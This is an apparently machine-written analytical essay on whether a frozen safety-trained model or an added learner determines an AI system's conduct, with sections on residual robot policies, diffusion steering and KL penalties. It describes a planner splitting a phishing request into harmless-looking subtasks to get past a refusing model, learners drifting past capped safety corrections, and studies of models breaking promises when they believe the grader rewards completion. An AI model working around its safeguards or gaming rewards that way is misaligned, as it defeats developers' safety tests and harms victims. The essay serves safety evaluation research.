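# Which part carries the values when a learner is added to a frozen AI model

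## What is a frozen-plus-adaptive system, and how can one tell which part carries its values?

A frozen-plus-adaptive system is an AI system in which one part has stopped learning and another part is still learning. Consider a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer then freezes the model, so that it no longer changes, and puts a second program, a planner, in charge of it. The planner receives a job, splits it into subtasks, sends these to the language model and assembles the replies. Each finished job earns the planner a reward, and training changes the planner so that it earns more. Eventually the planner receives a job that it could finish faster through fraud. The language model tends to refuse such requests, but the planner is rewarded only for finishing, and it isn't obvious which of these will determine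 what the whole system does.

Two recent systems have roughly this shape. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, which has four modules: a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator. All four start from the same 7-billion-parameter language model, but only the planner learns. Its reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and every step receives that same reward. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner of the same size, trained to write subtasks for much bigger models that it cannot change, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planner receives 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a plan that the software can't read. Neither team was studying safety,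 and their tasks include mathematics, coding and search. But neither reward depends on how the answer was reached, so any restraint in these systems has to come from something other than the reward.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each thing the system could do next, given what the system has observed. A reward is a number that scores the result. Reinforcement learning lets a policy act, collects the rewards and shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. A language model's policy is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Safety training then adjusts them to give the model certain dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in particular ways in particular situations, such as refusing to help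 with a crime. Weights are frozen when nothing changes them any more.

Freezing a model has helped safety because people use the same model that passed the developer's tests. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety measures have so far had a last-mover advantage, because the developer finishes and tests the safety work before people use the model. A model that keeps learning on the job loses this advantage. The essay compares such learning to another round of training with a different objective, which is to do well at whatever job the model has. A frozen-plus-adaptive system is an in-between case, because the tested weights stay the same but a new, untested part keeps learning after the tests.

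### Where the frozen part can sit

A frozen part can stand in at least five positions relative to the learner.

1. It proposes and the learner corrects. A frozen robot policy puts out a movement, the learner adds an adjustment of its own (a residual), and the robot carries out the sum.
2. It is the reference that the learner pays for leaving. Training maximises the learner's reward minus a constant times its KL divergence from the frozen model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the constant sets the price of departing.
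3. It filters last. The learner proposes an action, and the frozen part lets it through, blocks it or puts another in its place.
4. It is a tool that the learner calls. The learner decides when to call it, what to send and what to do with the reply.
5. It is the network that an adapter modifies. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a network whose original weights stay put. The best-known kind is LoRA, which according to Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, typically matches full retraining while updating less than 1% of the parameters.

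Real systems mix these. AgentFlow's planner calls frozen modules and is also penalised during training for straying from a fixed reference policy. In a survey of the field, Jiang and colleagues sort agent systems by whether developers train the central model or the tools and memory around it. This helps identify what is frozen, but not which part determines the system's conduct, since a small trained part can steer a large frozen one, and a small frozen filter can block a large trained part's output.

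### Override and workaround

There are two ways a learner can stop a frozen disposition from taking effect. One is to override it. Suppose a frozen robot policy slows the arm whenever a person is near. A learner that corrects the policy's movements can add enough speed to cancel the slowdown, so the arm no longer slows down even though the frozen policy still outputs slow movements.

Suppose the planner's job calls for a phishing email, which the language model refuses to write. After some training, the planner instead sends two requests, one for a friendly reminder that customers should confirm their account details and one for a login page in the style of a bank. Each looks ordinary, and the model completes both. This workaround leaves the model's disposition to refuse intact. The model would still refuse the original request, and it would still pass a safety test by itself.

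A cap on how much speed the learner may add would stop the override. No similar cap would stop the workaround, because the learner changed only the model's input, never its output. A planner that can call several frozen models could also learn which of them refuses least. This could in principle happen in the system that *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes, where an 8-billion-parameter model is trained by reinforcement learning to choose among other language models as tools, guided by descriptions of how those models did on sample tasks.

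### Three tests

Here, a part of the system carries its values if replacing that part would change what the system does when its dispositions and its reward conflict. Three kinds of experiment provide evidence on whether a part meets this definition.

The swap test replaces one component and holds the rest fixed. Engineers already use it to measure how components contribute to ability. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied agents with four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection). They ran each module on either a small default model or a test model, and tried all 16 combinations. They then calculated each module's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of its average contribution to the success rate over every order in which the modules could be switched to the test model.

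Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, ran a test of safety close to a swap test. A language model had to choose one of three actions: check a prerequisite and then proceed, proceed at once, or do nothing. Zhu generated a recommendation from other agents beforehand, froze it, and then gave the model either that recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. Across four models, the violation rate in risky cases was 21.4% with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. The deciding model had the same weights in all three conditions, so its weights can't explain the difference. Part of the reason for the low rate without a message is that the models were less active, since the real message also helped them finish harmless versions of the tasks. The results also depended heavily on the message's content, particularly whether it recommended the check or skipped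 it. On a separate set of tasks, where the model needed the message to find the safe route, delivering it raised safe completion by 74.2 points. Zhu built these tasks to produce such contrasts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in real use, but they show that a model with the same frozen weights can behave well or badly depending on the messages it receives.

If swapping a part changes nothing, the part may still matter, because a later module that ignores its input will hide any change made before it. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) treats such a result as unresolved for this reason. For example, if a filter blocks nearly everything a planner proposes, replacing a reckless planner with a careful one could produce no visible change even though the two planners differ.

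The other problem is that components tend to come in fixed pairs. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed a public leaderboard of coding agents, each a language model inside a scaffold (the program that supplies its prompts, tools and retries). Of 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold. Over all 166 runs, the model seems to account for 53% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 38%. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds are properly crossed, the model accounts for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%, but the estimate is still uncertain, with an interval of 54% to 93% for the model's share. These results are about ability, and values could divide quite differently, but comparing finished products won't separate the parts' effects on values either.

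The reward test changes what the learner is rewarded for, lets it retrain while the frozen part stays the same, and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. Psychologists run a similar test on animals. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutrition drink, and before a later session the experimenters let them fill up on that flavour for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training then pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour, which suggests they had been pressing to get the drink. Pressing that continues regardless counts as a habit. Behaviour that comes from the frozen part should likewise persist when the reward changes, while behaviour that comes from the learner should change.

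Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter fails to make the outcome less valuable. The same error is easy to make with software. An experimenter who changes the reward only slightly, or stops the retraining early, will wrongly attribute the system's stable behavior to the frozen part.

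A recent experiment on language models illustrates how strongly a reward can affect behavior. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares two ways of training the same base model, one that rewards only the task and one that also subtracts a penalty when the model breaks the rules. Under restricted permissions, the model completed its task safely in 91.7% of attempts when trained with the penalty and 25.0% when trained without it, compared with 72.9% before either kind of training. The instructions were the same in both cases. The base model was also the same, so the experiment can't show how much a different one would have mattered.

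The conflict test trains the system on cases where its disposition and the reward disagree, and continues until its behaviour settles. The two must disagree because very different motives can produce the same behaviour when they favour the same action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers gave one copy of each version documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy documents saying that it rewards honesty. In a task where finishing meant breaking a promise, the late version broke it 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the honesty belief. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Anyone who had seen only how the late version behaved under the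 honesty belief would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

The "until it settles" part also matters. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a constitution with a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the character training. By the end the two were about equal, so the halfway and final results support opposite conclusions. The delay did not come from the rule itself, because character training without it slowed the learning about as much. Some traits did persist outside what the later training rewarded. Lying on an honesty test rose in the model without character training but barely rose in the character-trained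 ones.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator builds four versions of one system. The frozen part is either safe or unsafe. The learner's reward is either harmless, giving no encouragement to commit some forbidden act, or harmful, so that the act pays. The evaluator trains all four until they settle and counts how often each commits the act. These numbers are invented:

| | Harmless reward | Harmful reward |
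| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe frozen part | 2% | 60% |
| Unsafe frozen part | 10% | 90% |

Changing the reward from harmless to harmful adds 58 points with the safe frozen part and 80 with the unsafe one, an average of 69. Changing the frozen part from safe to unsafe adds 8 points under the harmless reward and 30 under the harmful one, an average of 19. The reward's average effect is more than three times as large, but this comparison is incomplete because the size of each effect depends on the other factor.

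The safe frozen part lowers the rate by 8 points or 30 points depending on the reward, and the difference of 22 comes from the combination of the two parts. The averages give half of the 22 to each part. They are the Shapley values for this table, and they add up to 88, the whole distance from 2% to 90%. This is a sensible convention for sharing out credit, but it doesn't locate the 22 points in either part. The question "which part carries the values?" has no one-word answer. By the definition above, the frozen part carries some of them, since replacing it under the harmful reward raises the rate from 60% to 90%, but even with the safe frozen part in place, the system still commits the forbidden act most of the time under that reward.

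The averages also depend on which replacement model and reward the evaluator chose. A slightly less unsafe model, or a smaller reward for the forbidden act, would have produced different averages. There is no natural common unit for comparing the size of a change in reward with the size of a change in model.

Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale. Bulut works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Predictions of how a known model would do in a known scaffold it had never run in missed by 7.4 percentage points on average when effects were added in log-odds, and by 13.7 when raw rates were added. If the invented table is converted to log-odds, the harmful reward adds about 4.3 with the safe frozen part and 4.4 with the unsafe one, so the interaction nearly vanishes.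 Raw rates still matter to someone who cares about the number of forbidden acts, because 30 extra percentage points of harm are just as harmful whichever scale is used. But a finding that the two parts interact is weaker if it doesn't specify the scale.

Rescaling the scores cannot remove an interaction in which the same change helps one system and hurts another. Gringras (2026) reports such a case in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. On a test of flattering the user, a scaffold that cuts up the prompt and recombines the answers lowered one model's measured safety by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. Averaging the two changes would hide both effects, since it gives a gain of only 1 point.

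### Is a frozen part an agent?

Another approach is to look for the part that is an agent and suppose that it carries the values. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but it slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the probability changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns this, it goes left, because heading right would now get the cheese only 30% of the time. This readiness to change is what makes the mouse an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if someone widened the pipe.

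The definition can also be used to tell goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means. Similarly, if fraud no longer affects the planner's reward and the planner stops adjusting to how well fraud works, then fraud was only a means. This is close to the reward test, stated in causal language.

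Kenton and colleagues count the whole reinforcement learning process as an agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They say the learned policy alone is generally not an agent once frozen, because it will keep behaving as it did. In the opening system, then, the planner together with its training is an agent and the language model apparently isn't.

The frozen part can still affect the system's conduct even though it isn't an agent, just as the pipe leaks if someone swaps the rock for a smaller one. A developer may want a filter that refuses regardless of consequences, since no change in the rewards will alter its refusals. But when the two parts conflict, only the learner adjusts. Kenton and colleagues make a related point with a model in which a human can override the agent's chosen action. In that model, the agent's best policy generally depends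 on how the overriding works.

The first of two objections to dismissing the frozen part as a non-agent is that a process that did adapt shaped it. Kenton and colleagues accept this and give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A safety-trained model is a clear case, and its training explains where its refusals came from. The training is less helpful for predicting what happens next, because the developers stopped adapting the model when they froze its weights and the planner has only begun to adapt.

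The second objection is harder to answer. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because humans usually change their behaviour when told that their actions now have different consequences. They note that one can tell humans this in ordinary language, but one can tell a frozen language model in the same way. If one writes in its prompt that the "delete" button now archives files and the "archive" button deletes them, a competent model will press the other button, with no change to its weights. Zhu's frozen models likewise changed their actions according to the message they received. Describing the model's policy as an unchanged rule from prompts to actions doesn't resolve the objection, because one could describe the well-informed human in the same way.

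Whether the frozen model adapts therefore depends on whether one counts the prompt as something the policy observes or as the way the system learns about its world. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence in their own method, where what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their example is a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" picks actions on the advice of a "critic" that predicts their reward. A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different goals, the actor following the advice and the critic trying to predict accurately, while a coarse model contains a single agent pursuing reward. An analyst who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The same mistake is possible with a planner and a frozen language model, because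 someone who analysed only the language model could find nothing in it that aims at fraud, even though the pair commits fraud whenever fraud is profitable.

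## How far can a learner that adds corrections override a frozen policy?

Engineers often have a robot controller that works only some of the time. It may be a program that somebody wrote by hand or a neural network that imitates human demonstrations, and retraining it can be slow, unstable or impossible. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, left the controller alone and trained a second network to add a residual correction to each of its actions. If the frozen base policy would take action π(s) in situation s, and the learned correction is f(s), the robot carries out

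π(s) + f(s).

An action here is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, so two actions can be added together. The correction network initially outputs zeros, so the robot at first behaves exactly as the base policy would. Reinforcement learning then changes the corrections.

The base policy is part of the learner's environment. In situation s, the base policy outputs an action π(s), the learner adds a correction a, and the action taken is π(s) + a. If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′, then adding correction a leads to s′ with probability T(s, π(s) + a, s′). To the learner, a base policy that slows a robot arm near people is no different from friction in a joint, because both change what its corrections achieve.

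### Why unlimited corrections can reach any policy

Suppose that some other policy π* earns the most reward. The learner can turn the base policy into π* by setting

f(s) = π*(s) − π(s),

since the base action then cancels and leaves π*(s). This works for every target and every base, so a learner with unlimited corrections can reach the same policies whichever base it starts from. If the reward depends only on what the robot does, the best policy is also the same. Swapping a cautious base for a reckless one would change the corrections that the learner needs but not the best behaviour it can reach, so at the optimum the base carries none of the system's values. Ties are an exception. When several policies earn the top reward, the base can determine which one the learner reaches, because the corrections start at zero and nothing pushes them to change where they don't affect the reward.

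The argument holds only if the corrections can be large enough. Silver and colleagues scale every action to lie between −1 and 1. If the base policy outputs 0.8 and the target is −0.9, the correction has to be −1.7, which a network limited to the same range can't produce.

The learner also needs information about the action it is correcting. Many imitation policies are partly random, so in the same situation they may go left or right around an obstacle. A correction that depends only on the situation can cancel the average of these actions but not the random part. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) found that the original method worked on a block-lifting task when the base policy was predictable but failed when it was random. The researchers fixed this by having the critic, which predicts reward, evaluate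 the whole action instead of the correction alone. Other designs also feed the base action into the correction network, so the correction can cancel that action exactly.

Silver and colleagues tested their method on six simulated tasks. Approximate success rates for five of them were:

| Task | Base policy alone | Base plus corrections | Learning from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a block | 50% | 100% | 100% |
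| Push a slippery block | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up and place a block | 50% | 100% | 100%, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | 15% | 80% | almost none |
| Drag odd objects with a hook over bumps | 55% | just under 80% | no better than chance |

In the first three tasks, the learner reached the same success rate with or without a base policy, as the argument predicts. In the hook tasks, the robot receives a reward only when the object reaches the target, and the learner without a base policy never touched the hook. Only the learner with a base policy came near the optimum, although in principle both had the same one. Silver and colleagues describe the output of a poor base policy as "hints" that guide exploration.

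A base that guides exploration could also preserve its own dispositions for a while. If a careful base never takes actions close to a forbidden one, a learner that makes small changes to those actions may not discover that the forbidden one is rewarded. I wouldn't call this a safeguard, though, since one accidental success could be enough for the learner to build on.

### Why a cap on each step may not cap the result

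Most recent designs limit the correction. The robot carries out

a = a_base + λ × a_residual,

where λ is a small number. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, use values from 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the task. The learner can now reach only those policies that stay within its allowance of the base policy in every situation. If the base commands a full stop and λ is 0.1, the learner can make the robot creep but can't make it drive at full speed. The base therefore affects the optimum, and swapping it can change the final behaviour.

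But small changes can add up. Suppose a frozen policy keeps a mobile robot 1 metre away from people, and a learner may shift the robot by up to 5 cm per step. The reward favours short routes, so the learner pushes toward people every time. If the base policy doesn't react, the metre is gone after 20 steps. If the base instead undoes half of any deviation at each step, the shift d follows

next d = 0.5 × d + 5 cm.

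The shift goes from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 cm and settles at 10 cm, where the base removes 5 cm per step, as much as the learner adds. In general, the shift settles at the learner's cap divided by the fraction that the base undoes per step. If the base undoes only 10%, the shift reaches half a metre, and if it undoes 5%, the shift eventually reaches the full metre. The cap is 5 cm in each case, so you can infer little from it unless you also know how the base reacts.

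How far the learner can move the robot also depends on how actions are defined. The example assumes that actions are movements relative to the robot's current position, as in one of the two sets of tasks that Ma and colleagues use. In the other set, actions are absolute joint positions. If the base always commands the same position and the learner can change that command by up to 5 cm, the robot stays within 5 cm of that position however long it runs. The drift returns if the base calculates each new position from the robot's current one.

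Many imitation policies also observe the scene only every few steps. One of the base policies that Ma and colleagues use predicts 16 actions and carries out 4 of them before it observes again. In the example, the learner could add 20 cm in that time. If the base then undid half of the deviation, the shift would build up to 40 cm instead of 10 cm.

I have also assumed that the frozen policy reacts equally well at every distance. If nobody came within a metre in the demonstrations it learned from, it has no example of how to back away from 60 cm and may react badly or not at all. In that case the learner is working around the policy instead of overriding it, because the policy still keeps its distance in familiar situations, but the learner has moved the robot out of them.

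### What limited corrections can do

Even tiny corrections can matter. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot has to insert a peg into a hole with sub-millimetre precision. With λ set to 0.1, their method reached a 100% success rate within a million steps. When they plotted 1,024 actions with and without the learned correction, the two sets were almost indistinguishable, but the critic's estimates of future reward were 0.27 higher on average with the correction. The robot loses one point per step until it succeeds, so the estimated gain from a single correction was about a quarter of a step.

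Someone who monitored only the size of the corrections would have missed this effect. Peg insertion is an extreme case because a tiny difference in position separates success from failure. Moving half a millimetre doesn't break a rule about keeping a metre away, but rules about how hard to grip or where to cut could be as sensitive to small corrections as peg insertion is.

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, applied a correction method called ResFiT to a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The base policy learned from about 1,000 human demonstrations. The correction network received the camera images, the joint positions and the base action, and the only reward was 1 for success. In one task, the robot had to put a woolly ball in a container but kept failing to grasp it. Its success rate rose from 14% to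 64% after 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot time. In another task, where one hand passes a package to the other, the success rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts. These gains are probably real, because the researchers compared the policies blind and from matched starting positions.

Ankile and colleagues write that the base policy acts as an "implicit safety constraint", because policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. Their method values later success less than earlier success, which gives the learner some incentive to hurry, so the base policy's gentler behavior may have survived a reward that mildly opposed it. However, they report no measurements of aggressiveness, and the real robot also had force limits and a collision checker.

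They also say that their method can't discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable. This is consistent with the argument about unlimited corrections, which concerns what the learner could reach in principle rather than what it finds in a few hundred attempts close to the base. They would like to relax the limit by training the improved behaviour back into the base and then learning new corrections on top. That would weaken the cap considerably, because ten rounds with a cap of 0.1 each could move an action by 1.0, half the range from −1 to 1.

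Dodeja and colleagues limit when the learner may act, not how much it may add. Their program estimates the base policy's uncertainty from either how far the current situation is from the nearest one in its training data or how much several copies of the policy disagree. The base acts alone when the uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise the robot adds the learner's correction. The threshold shrinks to zero during training "to let the residual policy [the learner] take over".

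With a constant threshold, the system failed to rise much above the base policy's performance. A permanent gate of this kind therefore preserves the frozen policy's behaviour, so someone who wants more reward will remove it. The gate is also weak as a safety measure because it protects whatever the base is confident about. In two simulated kitchen tasks, the base had learned from undirected demonstrations, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. With the distance measure, the learner couldn't improve on the base. For safety, I would worry more about the reverse case, in which a base with good habits is uncertain in an unusual emergency and the gate gives control to the learner.

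### Does the share of frozen actions show who is in charge?

Another design has the frozen policy and the learner each propose a complete action. In Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, a critic estimates the future reward of both proposals, and the robot carries out the one with the higher estimate:

a = whichever of a_frozen and a_learner has the higher Q(s, a),

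where Q is the critic's estimate. The critic also assumes that the robot will go on choosing in this way, so its estimates take account of the frozen policy's help later in the task. In a real task where the robot had to hang a cloth on a hook, the combination succeeded 85% of the time and the imitation policy alone 65%. In a harder version of a block-lifting task, with the block partly out of the camera's view, the imitation policy failed every time and the combination succeeded in 95% of trials.

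I think counting how often such a robot carries out the frozen policy's proposal would be a poor way to measure which part controls it. The critic learns from the reward, so the robot takes the frozen action only when the critic predicts that it will bring at least as much reward as the alternatives. The frozen policy could supply nearly every action in ordinary work and still be overridden every time a forbidden alternative brought more reward. The count would be informative only during a conflict test.

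The frozen policy's action can also prevail because the alternative is never tried. Hu and colleagues point out that if the critic's initial estimate for the best action is too low, the robot may never try it, and the estimate may never improve. They propose a variant that sometimes picks the lower-rated action at random, which removes this unintended protection for the frozen policy's action.

Dodeja and colleagues plotted the percentage of actions that came from the base alone under their gate. When the threshold shrank to a fixed minimum instead of zero, this percentage began to rise again once the threshold reached the minimum. They take this to mean that the best policy stays in situations covered by the base's training. But the success rate was lower than with a threshold that shrank to zero, so the learner did better when it had more freedom to depart from the base.

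### When the base's intentions are supposed to win

In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020), the base policy is a human pilot. The learner corrects the pilot's commands to prevent crashes, without knowing where the pilot wants to go. If this were its only aim, the learner could prevent every crash by cancelling the pilot's commands and keeping the vehicle still. To rule this out, Schaff and Walter train it to make the smallest corrections that keep a general safety reward above a set minimum.

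The learner can still produce any policy by setting the correction to target minus base, but the objective now penalizes the distance between the two. The optimum therefore depends on the pilot's choices. If the pilot heads for a different landing place, the best correction will normally let the craft go there. Like a KL penalty, this is a soft bound. In a simulated lunar lander and a simulated quadrotor, with both human and artificial pilots, the assistant improved performance and reduced crashes.

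If a pilot tried to crash, the learner would override the command, because the safety condition comes first. The pilot and the safety reward each carry some of the values, because replacing the pilot changes where the craft goes and replacing the reward changes what the assistant prevents. A developer could copy this design to protect a safety-trained base, with a minimum level of task success as the condition. The protection would then depend on how high the developer set the minimum, since the learner would depart from the base as far as necessary to meet it.

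### Choosing only the noise

In all of these designs, the learner can add something to the action that didn't come from the frozen policy. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) remove that ability in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*. A diffusion policy produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. With a suitable procedure, the same noise in the same situation always gives the same action. The noise normally comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, but here the learner picks it and the frozen policy turns it into an action.

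With about 40 practice episodes of steering, a policy that had learned from 10 demonstrations went from putting a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials to 9 of 10. Steering also improved π0, a pretrained robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, from turning on a toaster in 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20. In a simulated task, it raised π0's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100%, while an existing residual method barely improved it. This is another case where a learner failed to find a policy it could reach in principle. The comparison may be a little unfair to residual methods, though, because Ankile and colleagues found that this older one needed about 200 times as many steps as their own residual method on a simulated task.

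If the frozen policy can't turn any noise into a particular action, the learner can't make the robot take that action, and it has no equivalent of target minus base. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that a diffusion policy "will only output in-distribution actions", meaning actions like those in its training data. They qualify this elsewhere, noting that the policy matches its demonstrations only if the noise comes from the usual distribution, and that unusual noise may give unreliable actions. They therefore keep each number in the noise within a fixed limit, usually between ±1 and ±3 when the robot learns by practice.

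Noise within this range can still be unusual. π0 plans up to 50 movements at once, with separate random noise for each. To make learning easier, Wagenmaker and colleagues have the learner pick noise for one movement and repeat it for all the others. Random sampling would essentially never produce 50 identical draws, so the frozen policy receives inputs unlike those in its training. It still produced useful actions, but its confinement to familiar behaviour is partly an observed result and isn't guaranteed by the design.

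Even perfect confinement would leave the learner a lot of freedom. If the frozen policy makes the robot pass close to a person in 1 movement out of 100, the learner can find the noise that produces this movement and choose it every time. Passing close to people would then be the robot's normal behaviour, even though it would only make movements that the frozen policy already makes.

The learner can also combine familiar movements into something new. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested ten simulated tasks on which the frozen policy alone succeeded at most 3% of the time. Steering raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on one task, and to 53% on another. Two tasks stayed at 0%, so the frozen policy does set limits, but Wagenmaker and colleagues say they have no clear way to predict how much improvement is possible. A safety test of the frozen policy's typical runs could easily miss what the steered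 system will do.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also came close to a swap test. They trained three frozen policies on demonstrations from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators, and steered each one with the same reward. The three differed clearly at first but ended with similar success rates. The one that learned from inexperienced operators improved more slowly and, by the end, still needed somewhat more steps to finish.

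### From task success to values

All of these studies measure task success rather than values. The frozen policy and the reward nearly always favour the same result, such as placing a block on a target, and the policy falls short because it is clumsy. Nobody trained a base policy to avoid an action and then rewarded a learner for making the robot take it.

Conclusions about values depend on the assumption that a learner can cancel a restraint in the same way as it corrects a mistake. I think this is largely right when the learner's action is added to the base's, because the sum is the same whatever the reason for the base's action. A base policy might output a low speed because it is cautious or because someone calibrated it badly, and the same correction works in both cases. But the corrections needed may differ in size. Fixing a grasp may take a few millimetres, while breaking a rule about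 distance may take a metre, so a cap that allows the first could still block the second. The base's reaction to small deviations therefore matters a great deal when corrections are capped.

One also has to assume that breaking the rule earns more reward and that the learner discovers this. The robots in these studies practised short tasks for minutes or hours, so their failure to find very different strategies is weak evidence that a learner would also fail with more time, better exploration or a reward that makes the forbidden act easy to discover.

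A robot's position correction, such as 5 cm, has no exact equivalent in a language model. The closest is a learner that adds corrections to the scores a frozen model gives to each possible next word. The cancellation argument holds there too, since a large enough correction can make any word the most likely one, including the first word of an answer that the model would have refused to give. An adapter adds its correction to the weights instead, where a cap on the size of the change is an even less reliable guide to how much the output can change.

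## Does penalising departures from the frozen model preserve its values?

A developer can also leave the learner free to choose any action but charge it for departing from the frozen model. Many language models learn this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. The learner starts as a copy of the frozen model, which according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is usually the version that has just finished learning from example answers. Training maximises

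average reward − β × KL(learner ‖ frozen model).

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the learner's probability for an output divided by the frozen model's probability for the same output, averaged over the learner's own outputs. It is measured in nats, and β is the penalty per nat. The finished system usually runs without the frozen model, which therefore affects the system only by shaping the learner during training.

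### What a reward can outbid

Imagine that the learner moves a little probability from output b to output a. It gains the difference in reward, r(a) − r(b). It pays β times the difference between ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] and ln[π(b)/π₀(b)], where π is the learner's probability and π₀ the frozen model's. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, because otherwise a further shift would help. Rearranging gives

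π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β],

a ratio that *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, also states. Each output's new probability is therefore proportional to its frozen probability times exp(reward/β).

Now take a frozen model that commits a harmful act once in a million times, and otherwise does something harmless that earns no reward. The optimal learner commits the act this often:

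| Reward/β for the harmful act | Multiplier | Frozen chance of one in a million | Frozen chance of one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 13.8 | about 1 million | about 50% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8% | 33% |

The two acts become equally likely when reward/β reaches the logarithm of a million, about 13.8. If the frozen model's odds of choosing the rewarded act were a thousand times lower, this threshold would rise only to 20.7, because it grows with the logarithm of the odds against the act, while reward/β grows in proportion to the reward. With a reward of 1 for a success and β set to 0.05, reward/β is already 20.

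If the frozen model gives an output zero probability, no reward is enough to make the learner produce it. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the KL divergence is finite only if the learner also gives zero probability to every output the frozen model excludes. The penalty therefore preserves these exclusions, but a large enough reward can make the learner produce outputs that the frozen model only makes unlikely. Language models exclude few outputs completely, because they usually give every possible next word some probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a whole answer can therefore be extremely unlikely without being impossible.

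Under a KL penalty, the frozen model carries some of the values. A learner with unlimited corrections reaches the same optimum from any frozen model, but with the penalty, swapping in a frozen model with a thousand times higher odds of the harmful act also multiplies the learner's odds by a thousand. The learner's log-odds of the act equal the frozen model's log-odds plus reward/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. The two terms add without interacting, and β gives them a common unit for comparison that they would otherwise lack.

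This describes only the optimum. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that the penalty gives a robot only limited safety guarantees during training. It changes what the robot learns to prefer but, unlike a hard bound on corrections, doesn't check individual movements.

### When the frozen model only imitates trustworthy people

Keeping the learner close to the frozen model helps only if the frozen model itself behaves well. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this approach can fail even when the frozen model learned from people who never misbehaved.

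Their argument concerns some trusted people, an imitator that learned from them, and a learner that is penalised for departing from the imitator. The learner can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, without the learner being close to the people, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality as ordinary distances do. Suppose the people never commit some act and the imitator gives it one chance in a thousand. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it gives some probability to an act they never commit.

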